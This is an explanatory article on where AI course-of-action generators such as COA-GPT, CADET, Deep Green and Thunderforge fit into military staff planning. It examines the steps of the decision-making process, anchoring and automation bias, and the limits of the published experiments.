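# Where AI Course-of-Action Generators Sit in Military Staff Planning

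## How a staff develops courses of action and where a generator can enter

A course-of-action generator is software that takes a description of a military mission, the ground and the forces involved, and returns one or more complete ways of carrying out the mission. Recent ones use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and draft options in seconds. Two examples are COA-GPT, which drafts options for the commander to revise, and Thunderforge, which published accounts describe as both generating and critiquing options. Armies already had a method for producing options, and planners can use the software at several points in it. The choice of point probably matters, and so does a less often mentioned factor, whether the planners have come up with any ideas of their own before they read the software's.

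A staff is the group of officers and soldiers who plan and coordinate for a commander but don't command units themselves. In a US Army brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, the staff has sections for intelligence, operations, logistics, communications and other functions, and an executive officer who runs them and keeps them on schedule. The staff works out what the brigade could do, recommends an option, and turns the commander's choice into an order for the battalions, the brigade's subordinate units of several hundred soldiers each.

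The people who write a staff's options can be a much smaller group than the staff itself. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (LSCO is large-scale combat operations) says that in a division, the next formation up, they are usually the planners of one section working in their own cell, and that the rest of the staff may not give the result enough time or scrutiny.

A course of action (COA) is one complete option for accomplishing a mission: who does what, where, when and why. It starts as a single page with a map sketch and some text. In *Planning*, Pitts (2025), a retired colonel who has coached units at the Army's training centre in Hohenfels, Germany, describes the work needed to support that page. Planners need to know the decisive point and how much combat power it takes to win there. They need a force ratio for each place where a fight will happen, since an overall ratio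 can hide a local shortage. They also need to give each subordinate unit a task with a purpose. Pitts says it is better to tell a platoon to stop the enemy north of a certain point from reinforcing the objective than to tell it to occupy a firing position. The platoon then still knows what to do if it can't reach the position. A person or a computer program can produce a page that looks finished without doing any of this work.

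### The seven steps

The US Army's method is the military decision-making process (MDMP). The governing manual is Field Manual (FM) 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, now in its 2024 edition. The steps are old. The cover of the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual from the 1990s that the Army has since replaced, lists the same seven:

1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the headquarters above. The commander gives initial guidance and the staff divides up the hours. Mission analysis starts from the order, the guidance and that timetable.
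2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the order requires, what the enemy and the ground allow, and which part will be hard. The next step receives a problem statement, a mission statement, the commander's intent and firmer planning guidance.
3. COA development. Planners draft options within that guidance and hand on a sketch and a narrative for each.
4. COA analysis. The staff tests each option, usually in a wargame of action, reaction and counteraction, and repairs what breaks. The main product is a synchronisation matrix, a table of which unit does what at which moment.
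5. COA comparison. The staff weighs the surviving options against evaluation criteria and settles on a recommendation.
6. COA approval. The commander picks one, changes one, or sends the staff back to work. The decision goes to whoever is writing the order, with any last guidance.
7. Orders production. The staff writes the approved option up as an order and issues it to the subordinate units.

Staffs can return to earlier steps in the sequence. The Army definition in The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* includes the word "iterative", and a bad wargame can send planners back to step three. The work is also rougher in practice than the list suggests. Pitts describes wargames held in the middle of the night, with tired officers answering "no change" to every prompt until the matrix is full and the plan is no better than before.

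Headquarters that command several services use the joint planning process (JPP), which Joint Publication 5-0 sets out. It also has seven steps, which match the earlier ones almost one to one: planning initiation, mission analysis, the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and plan or order development. NATO's sequence is similar. In the table of contents of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), "framing the problem" falls under planning initiation, before mission analysis formally begins, and the commander's planning guidance comes at the end of mission analysis. That edition has a new annex on future planning considerations, with headings for space, cyberspace, deception and many other topics. No heading in the table of contents mentions artificial intelligence.

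### What narrows the options before anyone drafts them

Army planners screen each option against five criteria. An option is *feasible* if the unit can carry it out with the time, space and resources available. It is *acceptable* if the likely gain justifies the losses and the risk, and *suitable* if it accomplishes the mission and stays within the commander's guidance. It is *complete* if it covers the whole operation and assigns every major task to a unit. It is *distinguishable* if it differs from the other options in an important way, such as using a different main effort or route.

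The staff screens each option as pass or fail, then ranks the ones that pass in a separate evaluation step. Of the five screening criteria, distinguishability looks like the one most at risk when drafting takes little effort. Three options drafted in three seconds are of little use if they all cross the river at the same bend and differ only in the order of the units.

The suitability test already refers to the commander's guidance, which rules out many courses of action. According to Pitts's summary of the doctrine, commanders should give guidance when they receive the order, refine it after mission analysis, and refine it again before the order becomes final, though he adds that not all of them do. The guidance can be specific. From the Green Notebook's *What Are My Options?* (2024) describes a commander who might accept more risk to the force in phase one and little or none in phase two,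 and who might tolerate almost no risk in the artillery plan because everything else depends on it. If phase one were a river crossing and phase two the fight on the far bank, this guidance would rule out, before anyone drew it up, a plan that crosses cautiously and then takes large risks on the far bank.

The chart in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists the inputs to COA development: an operational approach, an approved mission statement, the commander's intent and the commander's guidance for developing options.

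When guidance is thin, staff officers narrow their options by habit. Pitts warns officers who have been through six desert exercises against bringing the same long-range plan to the closed, hilly country of Hohenfels. Because guidance or habit always constrains the staff's options, they should not be treated as a pure sample of human thinking against which to judge a machine. A fair comparison gives the staff and the generator the same guidance. A generator that lacks the commander's limits on risk may well return a wider range of options, but some of the additional ones will be options the commander has already ruled out.

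### The step and the order

People who ask where a generator belongs in planning are often asking both which step the staff uses it in and whether the planners have written down their own options before they see its output.

Most writing on the subject deals with which planning steps could use AI. *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación*, an English-language article with a Spanish title, proposes uses for AI in US Army planning over the next five to ten years. They cover nearly every step of the MDMP: predicting enemy approach routes in mission analysis, producing a wider range of options in COA development, running thousands of simulated wargames in COA analysis, estimating each option's chance of success in comparison, and formatting the order. According to the article, an existing Army tool, the Automated Planning Framework, generates options, picks the best one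 and writes the execution plan, though such programmes are in their infancy. A staff could adopt all of this without answering the second question.

A generator can enter course-of-action development in three ways. In the *machine-first order*, planners see the generator's options before writing their own. In the *human-first order*, they write their own options before seeing the generator's. In the *parallel order*, planners and the generator work on the same problem separately, and someone then compares the results.

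The planning step at which a generator is used doesn't determine whether the human or the machine proposes ideas first. *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025), written for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, suggests using NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the military's unclassified network, to analyse and compare courses of action that have already been proposed. This is human-first if people proposed them. But one of the article's sample prompts asks for a route-planning strategy for a battalion advancing through mountains, and a planner who enters that prompt before coming up with any ideas is working machine-first. Pharathikoune sensibly insists that a subject-matter expert review every response, but this applies equally in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the expert had an idea beforehand.

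Whether planning was human-first also depends on whether one means the planners or the commander. If the commander looks through the tool's output before giving planning guidance, planners who never touch the tool will sincerely believe they worked human-first, even though the commander who guided them did not.

Something similar happens when a staff uses AI only in mission analysis, to digest the order and the intelligence reports, and drafts every option by hand. An AI error can still misdirect those options, because mission analysis produces the problem statement, even though this looks like the most cautious placement. Pitts gives an example of how the problem depends on the forces available. A unit must take an objective behind a belt of obstacles, which an enemy anti-tank platoon covers with fire. If the unit has an engineer company, the breach is easy once the anti-tank weapons are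 gone, so the planners will look for ways to suppress or destroy that platoon. Without the engineers, the enemy is the same but the hard part is getting through the obstacles. The planners may then look for options that avoid closing on the objective, or ask the higher headquarters for help. If a summarising tool misses the line in the order that removes the engineers, the staff will draft its options by hand for the wrong problem.

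Evaluation criteria are the other route for a tool's influence. Army staffs commonly draft them at the end of mission analysis, while the Marine Corps chart lists them as an output of COA development, one step later. Suppose a staff scores two crossing sites out of five, giving the northern site 5 for speed and 2 for concealment, and the southern site 2 and 4. With equal weights, the northern site wins 7 to 6. If concealment counts double, the southern site wins 10 to 9. If the staff took its weights from a tool's suggestion, that suggestion determined the recommendation, even though no planner saw a machine-written option. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns more generally against overreliance on quantitative metrics in planning with AI. In this example, the totals look like a finding but mostly reflect the choice of weights.

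### Anchoring and automation bias

Two psychological effects explain why the order might matter. *Anchoring* is the pull of a first proposal or number on later judgments. If planners are told that a crossing will take six hours, their own estimates will tend to gather around six, even when they think the figure is wrong and try to correct for it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can lead a planner to follow bad advice, such as a recommended bridge site whose banks are too steep for the bridge. It can also lead a planner to miss something the tool left out. For example, if the tool returns nothing at the southern site, the staff may never look there.

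Staffs can anchor on a person's proposal as well as a machine's. Pitts recalls an operations officer who slapped the map and announced the position from which Pitts's tank company would support an attack. A large hill stood between that position and the objective. Pitts pointed this out, but not every junior officer would have, and a senior officer's confident first proposal can steer a plan as much as software can. Planners who sketch a course of action before using a generator can also become attached to that first sketch.

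A planner can avoid automation bias and still be anchored by a machine's option. They might check every slope and distance in it, yet never consider crossing anywhere else. Expert review addresses automation bias but probably does much less about anchoring, because the expert reviews only the options presented. In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) wants officer training to include planning exercises with mandatory reflection phases, to reduce automation bias and strengthen independent judgment. Whether reflection also reduces anchoring seems to depend on when it happens. If planners pause only after reading the machine's plan, they have already missed the chance to form their own first idea.

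### Ninety-six minutes before a river crossing

Suppose a brigade has 24 hours before it must cross a river. By the Army's usual rule, the headquarters keeps one third of the time, 8 hours, and leaves 16 for the battalions to plan and rehearse. Pitts cites FM 5-0 as proposing 30 percent of available time for mission analysis and 20 percent for COA development. Applied to the headquarters' 8 hours, that gives 144 minutes for mission analysis and 96 for drafting options, with four hours left for everything else. Applied to all 24 hours, the percentages would use time reserved for the battalions. A staff that wants three options therefore has 32 minutes to draft each one.

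If mission analysis went well, the staff already knows where the river is narrow enough to bridge, where the approaches will bear heavy vehicles, and where crossing is impossible. In this example, seven planners have a generator. Entering the mission, the guidance and the map data takes six minutes, and the generator returns three options almost at once. The table shows one plausible way to spend the 96 minutes under each order, in planner-minutes (seven planners for 96 minutes makes 672). The split is illustrative and does not come from doctrine.

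| Order | Drafting before seeing any machine option | Running the tool, and early checks of its output | Checking, revising and comparing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-first | 0 | 42 | 630 |
| Human-first | 420 | 42 | 210 |
| Parallel | 330 | 132 | 210 |

Working machine-first, the planners have three options on the screen at minute six and an hour and a half to check them, which allows 30 minutes per option with everyone working on it. They could also stop early and leave the battalions an extra hour, which is the method's main attraction. The drawback is that none of the planners drafted an option before seeing the machine's. If all three options use the northern site, all seven planners are thinking about the northern site by minute seven, and a fourth option that one of them sketches at minute 70 is no longer independent of the other three.

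A human-first staff spends an hour on two options of its own and writes them down. It then runs the tool and has 30 minutes to compare its two options with the tool's three, or to have the tool criticise the two it wrote. The generator's speed helps here too, since running it late takes no longer than running it early, but the staff runs short of time to read the output. Ten minutes for each machine option isn't enough to check a bridge site properly, and a tired staff could either dismiss all three or adopt one on trust.

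In the parallel order, five planners draft for 66 minutes while two run the generator and check its output, and all seven compare the options for the last 30 minutes. This leaves fewer people to draft, but the two checkers find some of the errors in the generator's options before the comparison. The order only works if the two groups don't talk to each other, which is hard in a brigade command post, often a few tents or vehicles. Someone also has to decide how to merge the two sets of options, and showing one set before the other could anchor that decision.

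The human-first and parallel orders both assume planners who can draft a decent option in about half an hour, which isn't a safe assumption. An older Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, reports that units had become significantly less able to carry out the process in detail and often omitted steps when time was short. A later U.S. Army handbook, *Military Decision-Making Process*, still aimed to reverse negative trends seen in exercises. Pitts found that the staffs he observed had invariably just formed and were on their first or second attempt. Such a staff may produce little in an hour of independent drafting, so the case for starting from a machine's draft is stronger than it would be for an experienced staff. But an inexperienced staff is also less able to tell when the machine's draft is bad.

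Drafting may not be what takes the time. Pitts describes an airborne battalion that wrote its order for seizing an airfield weeks before the exercise, so it wasn't short of time. The plan covered the parachute drop in detail, but the rest was just a line from the drop zones to the airfield and a circle around it. The attack went so badly that the commander couldn't say how much of the airfield his troops had cleared. At the review afterwards, Pitts gave him and his staff time to draw the plan they wished they had used, beginning with planning guidance. In 15 minutes they had a workable course of action that was much better than the original. This is one anecdote, and they had just fought over the ground, an advantage no staff has beforehand. Still, they took less than a sixth of the 96 minutes.

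## COA-GPT, which drafts options for the commander to revise

COA-GPT is an experimental planning tool from the US Army Research Laboratory. A commander describes a mission, a large language model drafts courses of action for it, and the commander picks one and types corrections. In two well-documented older tools, by contrast, a person supplied the idea for a course of action, and the computer filled in the details or simulated what might follow.

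### Older tools began with a person's sketch

CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, dates from around 2000. *Toward Practical Knowledge-Based Tools for Battle Planning and Scheduling* (Kott, Ground and colleagues, 2002), an artificial intelligence conference paper, describes the tool, and *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller account. The planner enters a sketch and a short statement, which together contain 2 to 20 high-level tasks, such as a task force attacking along a named route to destroy an enemy battalion. CADET breaks these into as many as 500 detailed actions, assigns units and routes, estimates losses and supplies, and works out how the enemy might react and how to respond. This takes about 20 seconds on a laptop, and the planner typically has a usable plan after 5 to 30 minutes of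 review and changes. In the Army's sequence, this is COA analysis, the step after drafting.

Kott and colleagues considered game-theoretic methods, which could have searched for a strategy automatically. They rejected these methods partly because CADET's plan had to follow the user's chosen strategy, and it is hard to make a program that finds its own strategy follow someone else's.

Researchers tested CADET on five brigade scenarios from past exercises for which human staffs had written detailed plans by hand. They used CADET to produce rival plans, which a retired officer edited lightly. Nine judges, most of them serving officers, each graded four plans without knowing how they had been made. On a ten-point scale where 5 meant typical Army work, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. A human plan took an estimated 16 person-hours and a CADET plan 0.4, not counting the time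 to enter the sketch. The time saving is large enough to believe, but the evidence that the plans were similar in quality is weaker. With 36 gradings and a standard deviation of about 2, the test could easily have missed a real difference of one point.

The researchers also disguised some of the plans by adding spelling mistakes to CADET's and tidying up the human ones. Their averages imply that the tidied human plans scored about 5.0, compared with 3.9 for the same plans in their original style. This gap could also be due to chance. If it is real, the judges gave about one extra point for neatness, since the contents were identical.

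*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes how eight officers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, planned with CADET themselves. They had four hours of training on a set of linked tools that included CADET, then split into two groups of four. One group planned by hand and the other with the software, and the next day they swapped. Each group had to produce three sketched courses of action and one detailed plan. The software saved time mainly in the detailed planning, since entering a sketch was not necessarily faster than drawing one on a map.

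The officers who used the software changed only 10 to 15 percent of the entries in the plan it generated. Rasch and colleagues took this to mean that the officers agreed with the rest. But they also report that the officers had trouble understanding the computer's synchronisation matrix, and they suggest that such a table may work only as shorthand for one's own thinking. The low rate of changes is therefore hard to interpret, since the officers might have left entries alone because they couldn't follow the plan.

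Rasch and colleagues also wondered whether the software would make plans less imaginative. They saw no sign of it, which they explained by noting that the officers drew their courses of action freehand and the software did nothing to restrict them. The experiment involved eight officers and two scenarios, and they didn't claim statistical significance. Even with a much larger version, we would learn little about a tool that draws the first sketch itself.

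DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gave people a similar role in its Deep Green programme. According to Washington Technology's *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'* (2007), a module called Commander's Associate would interpret plans from a commander's freehand sketches and speech, and another called Blitzkrieg would compute their possible effects. A third, Crystal Ball, would combine those effects with reports from the operation under way so that the commander could anticipate problems. Colonel John Surdu, the programme manager, says in AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* that people would generate the options and make the decisions, while the software helped them explore possible outcomes. By the end of the programme, he wanted Deep Green to analyse three options for each side and report back within three minutes.

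In *A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation*, Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues explain how one contractor's simulation would do this. It starts with a plan someone provides, stored as a chain of tasks, and adds a branch wherever events could go differently, such as when a unit reaches a road junction or meets the enemy. The result is a large graph of possible futures, including dead ends where no remaining task leads to the goal.

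DARPA also intended to fund a small effort to generate options by machine, although it reported in its call for proposals that leaders in the field "generally do not want machine-generated courses of action". Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* quotes the call. At first, the machine would have made "clever mutations" of options that people had drawn, so a person would have drafted first and the machine would have expanded the set.

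The contrast with COA-GPT is therefore real but not absolute. Kott and colleagues point to other researchers, including the makers of the 1998 tool FOX-GA, who were already working on software that would generate the scheme itself. Surdu also mentioned such work but chose not to do it. Leaving the first sketch to a person was at least partly a design decision, not only a result of the technology's limits at the time.

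### From the prompt to the simulation

COA-GPT uses AI at the start of the process, to draft options that the commander then revises. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) presented the prototype at a NATO symposium in Koblenz, Germany. They wrote instructions for two existing models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and a version of GPT-4 that also accepts images, rather than training a new one. Newer models have long since replaced both.

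The standing instructions, or system prompt, tell the model that it is a commander's assistant and should write as many courses of action as the commander asks for. It must give every friendly unit exactly one of two commands. A unit can either move to a point on the map and fight whatever it meets on the way, or attack a specific enemy unit.

The prompt also contains very short excerpts from military doctrine. They list six forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks, with a sentence or two of explanation. They don't cover how to cross a river or how much combat power an attacker needs. Any other tactical knowledge has to come from the model's original training.

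For each option, the model must write an overview explaining why the option is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. These are four of the Army's five screening criteria, and the rule that every unit gets a command roughly covers the fifth, completeness. The model therefore writes the justification for its own option. A staff could use the overview as a starting point for screening, but if they accept it without checking it, the option has not been screened.

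The user then supplies the mission. In the published experiment, friendly forces must cross a river from west to east "via multiple bridges", destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective called Lion East. The terrain text describes a river running north to south and gives the names and coordinates of four bridges. The forces are listed in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read easily, with each unit's identification number, type, side and position.

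A lot of planning is done before COA-GPT drafts an option. The mission text specifies that the force will use several bridges, so a plan to mass everything at one crossing would contradict it. Goecks and Waytowich show a sample option that the model named "Operation Multiple Bridges", as one might expect from the mission text. The list of forces also includes every enemy unit in the scenario and its position. A real staff would have an intelligence estimate with gaps and mistakes, and much of the skill in drafting is choosing an option that still works if the estimate is wrong.

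COA-GPT is designed to return several options, each with a name, a purpose and a picture of the planned movements. The commander picks one and types suggestions, and the model revises it until the commander is satisfied. The first draft takes seconds, and Goecks and Waytowich say a final version takes a few minutes, including the commander's corrections. Once the commander approves the plan, the software simulates it and reports the results.

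COA-GPT drafts the options first and the commander then revises them, although the commander can type in planning assumptions beforehand. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that tools like this could reduce the number of people a headquarters needs, so there may be no staff to write its own options.

COA-GPT also simulates a plan only after the commander has approved it based on a map and a short description. In the Army's process, the staff wargames the options before the commander approves one. A commander who disliked the simulation results could presumably go back and revise, but by then would have chosen one option and improved it over several rounds.

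### TigerClaw in StarCraft II

The experiment used Operation TigerClaw, an Army scenario in which a task force attacks across a dry river valley called the Thar Thar Wadi. The researchers ran it in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with a custom map and altered units. Siege tanks, for instance, stood in for Abrams tanks, with their range, speed and damage adjusted. The friendly side has 16 units: nine armour, three mechanised infantry, two aviation, one mortar and one reconnaissance. The enemy has 17, of which 12 are mechanised infantry.

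The game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Its ground units move to fixed positions at the three main crossings and fire when someone comes within range, while an aviation unit flies a set patrol over them. This is much simpler than a wargame of action, reaction and counteraction, because the enemy doesn't adapt to the plan. Goecks and Waytowich list a more responsive opponent among their aims for future work.

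A plan earns 10 points for each friendly unit that advances over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit it destroys. It loses 10 for each friendly unit lost and 10 for each unit that retreats over a bridge it has already crossed. It earns no points for seizing Lion East, the mission's objective.

The score can rank plans differently than a commander would. If all 16 friendly units cross once and destroy all 17 enemy units, but 10 of the 16 are lost, the plan scores 160 + 170 − 100 = 230 points. A more careful plan in which all 16 cross, destroy six enemy units and take no losses scores 160 + 60 = 220. The first plan scores higher even though it loses most of the task force, and many commanders would reject it for that reason.

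Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a human expert and two AI programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game repeatedly and adjusts to its score. One program learned from scratch, and the other followed a training sequence built from a single human demonstration. The expert played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

With text input and no human corrections, COA-GPT scored higher on average than all of the AI baselines. The version that also received a satellite image of the battlefield only matched the baselines. Two rounds of feedback raised the scores, and the best version of COA-GPT finished 3.4 percent below the human expert. This is impressive for a general-purpose language model that had about a page of instructions and no special training for the scenario.

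COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the baselines, even after feedback, while destroying about as many enemy units as the other methods. The expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich think COA-GPT may have lost more units because it gives each unit one command at the start, which the unit follows to the end, whereas the expert and the trained programs could react throughout the game.

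That explanation is plausible, and it makes the 3.4 percent hard to use, because the expert was controlling units during the battle rather than planning it in advance. A better comparison would have had the expert write one command for each unit and then watch without intervening. The expert would probably have done worse under those rules, so COA-GPT's plans may be closer in quality to human plans than the score suggests, or even better. The experiment included no human plans, so it can't show whether this is true.

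The 50 runs for each version of COA-GPT also amount to only about five independent data points. The researchers generated five courses of action per version and ran each one 10 times, but StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, and they attribute the variation in scores to differences between the plans.

The paper compared COA-GPT's speed with the time it takes to train a reinforcement-learning program. The best such program needed 112,000 simulated battles of training and would need retraining if the terrain or forces changed. COA-GPT needed seconds and could take a new situation as text. This is an advantage over reinforcement learning, but an Army staff would not train such a program to plan an operation. The paper did not time a staff on the same problem or measure how long an officer would need to check the model's draft.

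### Two fixed sentences of feedback

In the feedback trials, the researchers gave the same human corrections to every plan COA-GPT produced. The first-round instruction was: "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit." In the second round, they told the model to send only the scout unit to the northern bridge, split the remaining ground units into two groups and move them towards the enemy's two artillery units.

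Using fixed wording was reasonable because it let the researchers compare versions of the tool without the results depending on who was typing. But it also meant that nobody in these trials looked at a draft, noticed a problem and decided what to say about it. The trials therefore couldn't show whether a commander would trust the machine too much or fail to think of another crossing site.

The round-two instruction is also most of a course of action, since it specifies which units go where and what they should aim for. The model still had to sort 13 ground units into two groups and write a command for each, but that is close to what CADET did with a planner's sketch. Some of the credit for the improved scores therefore belongs to whoever wrote the instruction, who evidently knew the scenario well. In practice, the tool would only do as well if its user had similar knowledge.

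Feedback also reduced the spread of the scores, which Goecks and Waytowich present as an improvement. It is one for a commander who wants reliable plans. But they also attribute the spread to the diversity of the plans, and if that is right, a smaller spread suggests that the five plans had become more alike. That would be expected, since all of them had received the same two instructions. The evidence is only a hint, because very different plans can earn similar scores, but more similar plans would be a drawback for a staff that wants three clearly different options.

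COA-GPT is designed to give a commander several courses of action to choose from, but the prompt used in the trials asked for only one. No user compared or chose between options, so the experiment didn't test whether COA-GPT offers a good range of them.

Goecks and Waytowich conclude that working with COA-GPT lets commanders explore a broader range of possibilities. That might be true, since a commander who can get a new draft in seconds may ask for more of them. But they measured how well the drafts performed in a game and how quickly the model produced them. Testing the tool's effect on people's ideas would require officers to write their own options, with and without seeing the model's first. A current model would probably write better plans than GPT-4 Turbo did, but rerunning the same experiment with one would not answer this question.

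### A shared map at Fort Irwin

The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) announced that COA-GPT was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. The laboratory published the announcement on 24 July, before the experiment ended, and it contains no results. It describes COA-GPT as a testbed whose parts researchers can swap, so the 2024 scores aren't a good guide to the present version.

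The most visible change in the new version is a graphic interface, developed with a company called Hyssos Tech, that lets leaders at several levels of command direct the AI by drawing on a shared map. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, says that getting a commander's intent across to machines is a major difficulty when the soldiers and systems involved are spread out.

This brings COA-GPT closer, at least on the surface, to the older tools CADET and Deep Green, which also started from a drawing. How close it really is depends on whether the commander or the model proposes first. The commander might draw two crossing sites on an empty map and ask the model to work out the rest, or might move an arrow on one of three options the model has already produced. The interface could support either order, and the laboratory's announcement doesn't favour one over the other.

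Sharing the map could also let whoever draws on it first influence the others. A battalion commander who sees the brigade commander's arrows already on the map is no longer starting fresh, whatever the software does. The brigade commander may want this, since subordinates are supposed to follow the higher plan. It would matter more among planners on a single staff, if the Army wanted independent ideas from them.

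The laboratory says COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but that can only be true of drafting the options. As in the river-crossing example, the options still have to be checked.

Marathe says that the Army is arming soldiers with AI, not replacing them. The role of planners is less settled. To its credit, the laboratory lists as future research how generative AI changes the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs, which new thinking skills planners will need, and how to arrange the work. The 2024 experiment left these questions out.

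### A South Korean design that runs from the order to the recommendation

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes something close to having software do the whole sequence and people judge the result. Two of the three researchers work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, and the third is at Inha University. The paper presents only a design, with no working system or test, so it is useful mainly for seeing where they think people belong.

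In this architecture, a language model reads the higher headquarters' order and extracts the assigned tasks, the purpose of the operation and the implied tasks, which the order doesn't state but the mission requires. Other models combine maps, weather and surveillance reports to estimate where the enemy is, including units that nobody has seen. The system then generates courses of action, simulates each against the enemy's most likely plan and recommends the best one on criteria such as chance of success and expected losses.

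Park and colleagues say the final decision must rest with a human commander. They also want the system to show how it reached each result and at which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage, so that commanders and staff can see what needs adjusting. They therefore prefer a chain of separate models, one for each planning step, to a single model that goes straight from raw data to a plan.

Until that point, though, it is hard to find a step that belongs to the staff. Park and colleagues, for example, define implied tasks as those the commander identifies by judgment, but then propose that a language model extract them from the text of the order. Officers do contribute earlier, because the simulation would learn partly from plans they had judged best in tactical discussions about other battles. But for the mission at hand, no one has to write down an option before the recommendation appears.

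Explanations, like expert review, would probably help more with automation bias than with anchoring. A clear explanation of why the northern crossing has the best chance of success gives the planner no information about a crossing the system never considered, and it may make the northern one harder to give up. With COA-GPT, the commander at least revises the plan while it is still a draft with no simulated result attached. In the Korean design, the options would reach the commander with their chances of success already calculated, and those numbers could also anchor the discussion.

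Park and colleagues might reply that nothing is missing, because they believe current AI can generate "all possible CoA options" if it has good data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. They presumably mean all the options that differ in some important way, since there are far too many plans to list every one. In TigerClaw, telling each of the 16 friendly units to attack one of the 17 enemy units gives 17^16 possible plans, or about 5 × 10^19, before counting any orders to move. Someone has to decide which differences are important, and in this design the software would do that too.

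In a conventional staff, the intelligence officer plays the enemy in the wargame and has good reason to look for weaknesses in the plan. Park and colleagues suggest that the model that generates friendly courses of action could also generate the enemy's, provided it has learned the enemy's doctrine. But if the model tends to overlook a southern crossing, for example, it may do so for both sides, and the plan would then appear safe in simulation.

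The architecture could include a human step without much redesign. Mission analysis comes before option generation, and Park and colleagues say it needs more precision than any other stage because mistakes there lead to flawed courses of action. A staff could check and correct the mission analysis, then sketch an option or two of its own while the software generates and simulates the rest. The commander would then compare the software's recommendation with the staff's own work.

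## Thunderforge, described as both generator and critic

Planners can use a language model without asking it for a course of action. In 2023, planners at Marine Corps University tried a system called Hermes, which let them ask a language model questions while they planned. People write the options and the model answers their questions, but some questions come close to asking for an option. A planner who asks how many ships a port can unload in a day is checking an existing idea, while one who asks how to supply an island is asking the model for an idea. The same session can therefore switch between human-first and machine-first order from one question to the next.

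Thunderforge, a Pentagon prototype that followed Hermes, has a much wider scope. It connects language models to military simulations for headquarters that plan campaigns across whole oceans and continents. Officials, contractors and journalists have variously described it as software that writes options and as software that critiques plans people have written. A staff would work quite differently with each kind of software.

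### The contract of March 2025

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced the Thunderforge contract on 5 March 2025. Scale AI, which began by preparing data for other firms' AI, leads the work. According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Microsoft provides language models, and the defence company Anduril is building Scale's models into Anduril's Lattice modelling and simulation software. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* reports that DIU did not disclose the contract's value.

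Thunderforge's first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. Both command several services and use the joint planning process, and their plans are far larger and take far longer to write than a brigade's plan for a river crossing. Scale AI's white paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) says a theatre-level plan can take two years to write and small adjustments can take months.

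Staff officers probably spend much of that time collecting facts. Data on unit readiness, transport timetables, stockpiles and the load limits of bridges and ports is spread across separate computer systems, many of them old and incompatible. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* reports that they spend hundreds of hours gathering the data before they can analyse it. A tool that only gathered the data would save a lot of work without proposing anything.

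DIU wanted more than that when it invited bids in 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military was looking for software that could summarise large volumes of information, pick out patterns, draft plans and orders, and automatically wargame courses of action and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. The list doesn't include drafting courses of action as a separate task. A draft plan has to contain one, but the software could either choose it or write up one that the staff had chosen.

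### Who drafts the option in each description

DIU was a little more specific when it announced the contract. DevX's *Defense Innovation Unit launches Thunderforge AI project* restates the announcement as saying that Thunderforge would allow planners to take in large amounts of information, generate multiple courses of action and run AI-powered wargames. In that wording, planners generate the options with help from the software. They might ask the software for three options, or they might sketch an idea and have the software develop it.

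DIU and Scale told Breaking Defense that Thunderforge would help draft plans and would wargame alternative courses of action. Breaking Defense also expected the language models to draft planning documents for staff officers to review, but it based this on other recent military experiments.

An IEEE Spectrum article from later in 2025, excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, gives the clearest account of Thunderforge as a critic. An AI agent here is a program built around a language model that can carry out several steps by itself, such as querying a database and then starting a simulation. The article describes several agents critiquing war plans that people have already written, across different military domains, and flagging weaknesses that the human planners had neglected.

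In the same article, however, Dan Tadross, who heads Scale's public sector business, describes a system that generates the options itself. He says operators will move from being "in the loop", where they micromanage a single process, to being "on the loop", where they apply their judgment to those options.

By January 2026, Scale was more explicit that machine-first order was its goal. The white paper says Thunderforge is mainly for steps that need more expertise, such as COA development, rather than for speeding up routine planning paperwork, which language models can already handle. Current practice assumes that people do most of the planning with software in support. In the force that Scale wants, agents would make the "first pass" by proposing interpretations of events and options for responding, while people set the intent, apply judgment and own the risk.

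In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post published alongside the white paper, Tadross and Jonker (2026) add, using the future tense, that agents will run thousands of simulations overnight to test assumptions and validate courses of action.

Shortly before Indo-Pacific Command tried Thunderforge in an exercise, Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told a reporter that it was using a language model for "courses-of-action assessment" (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*).

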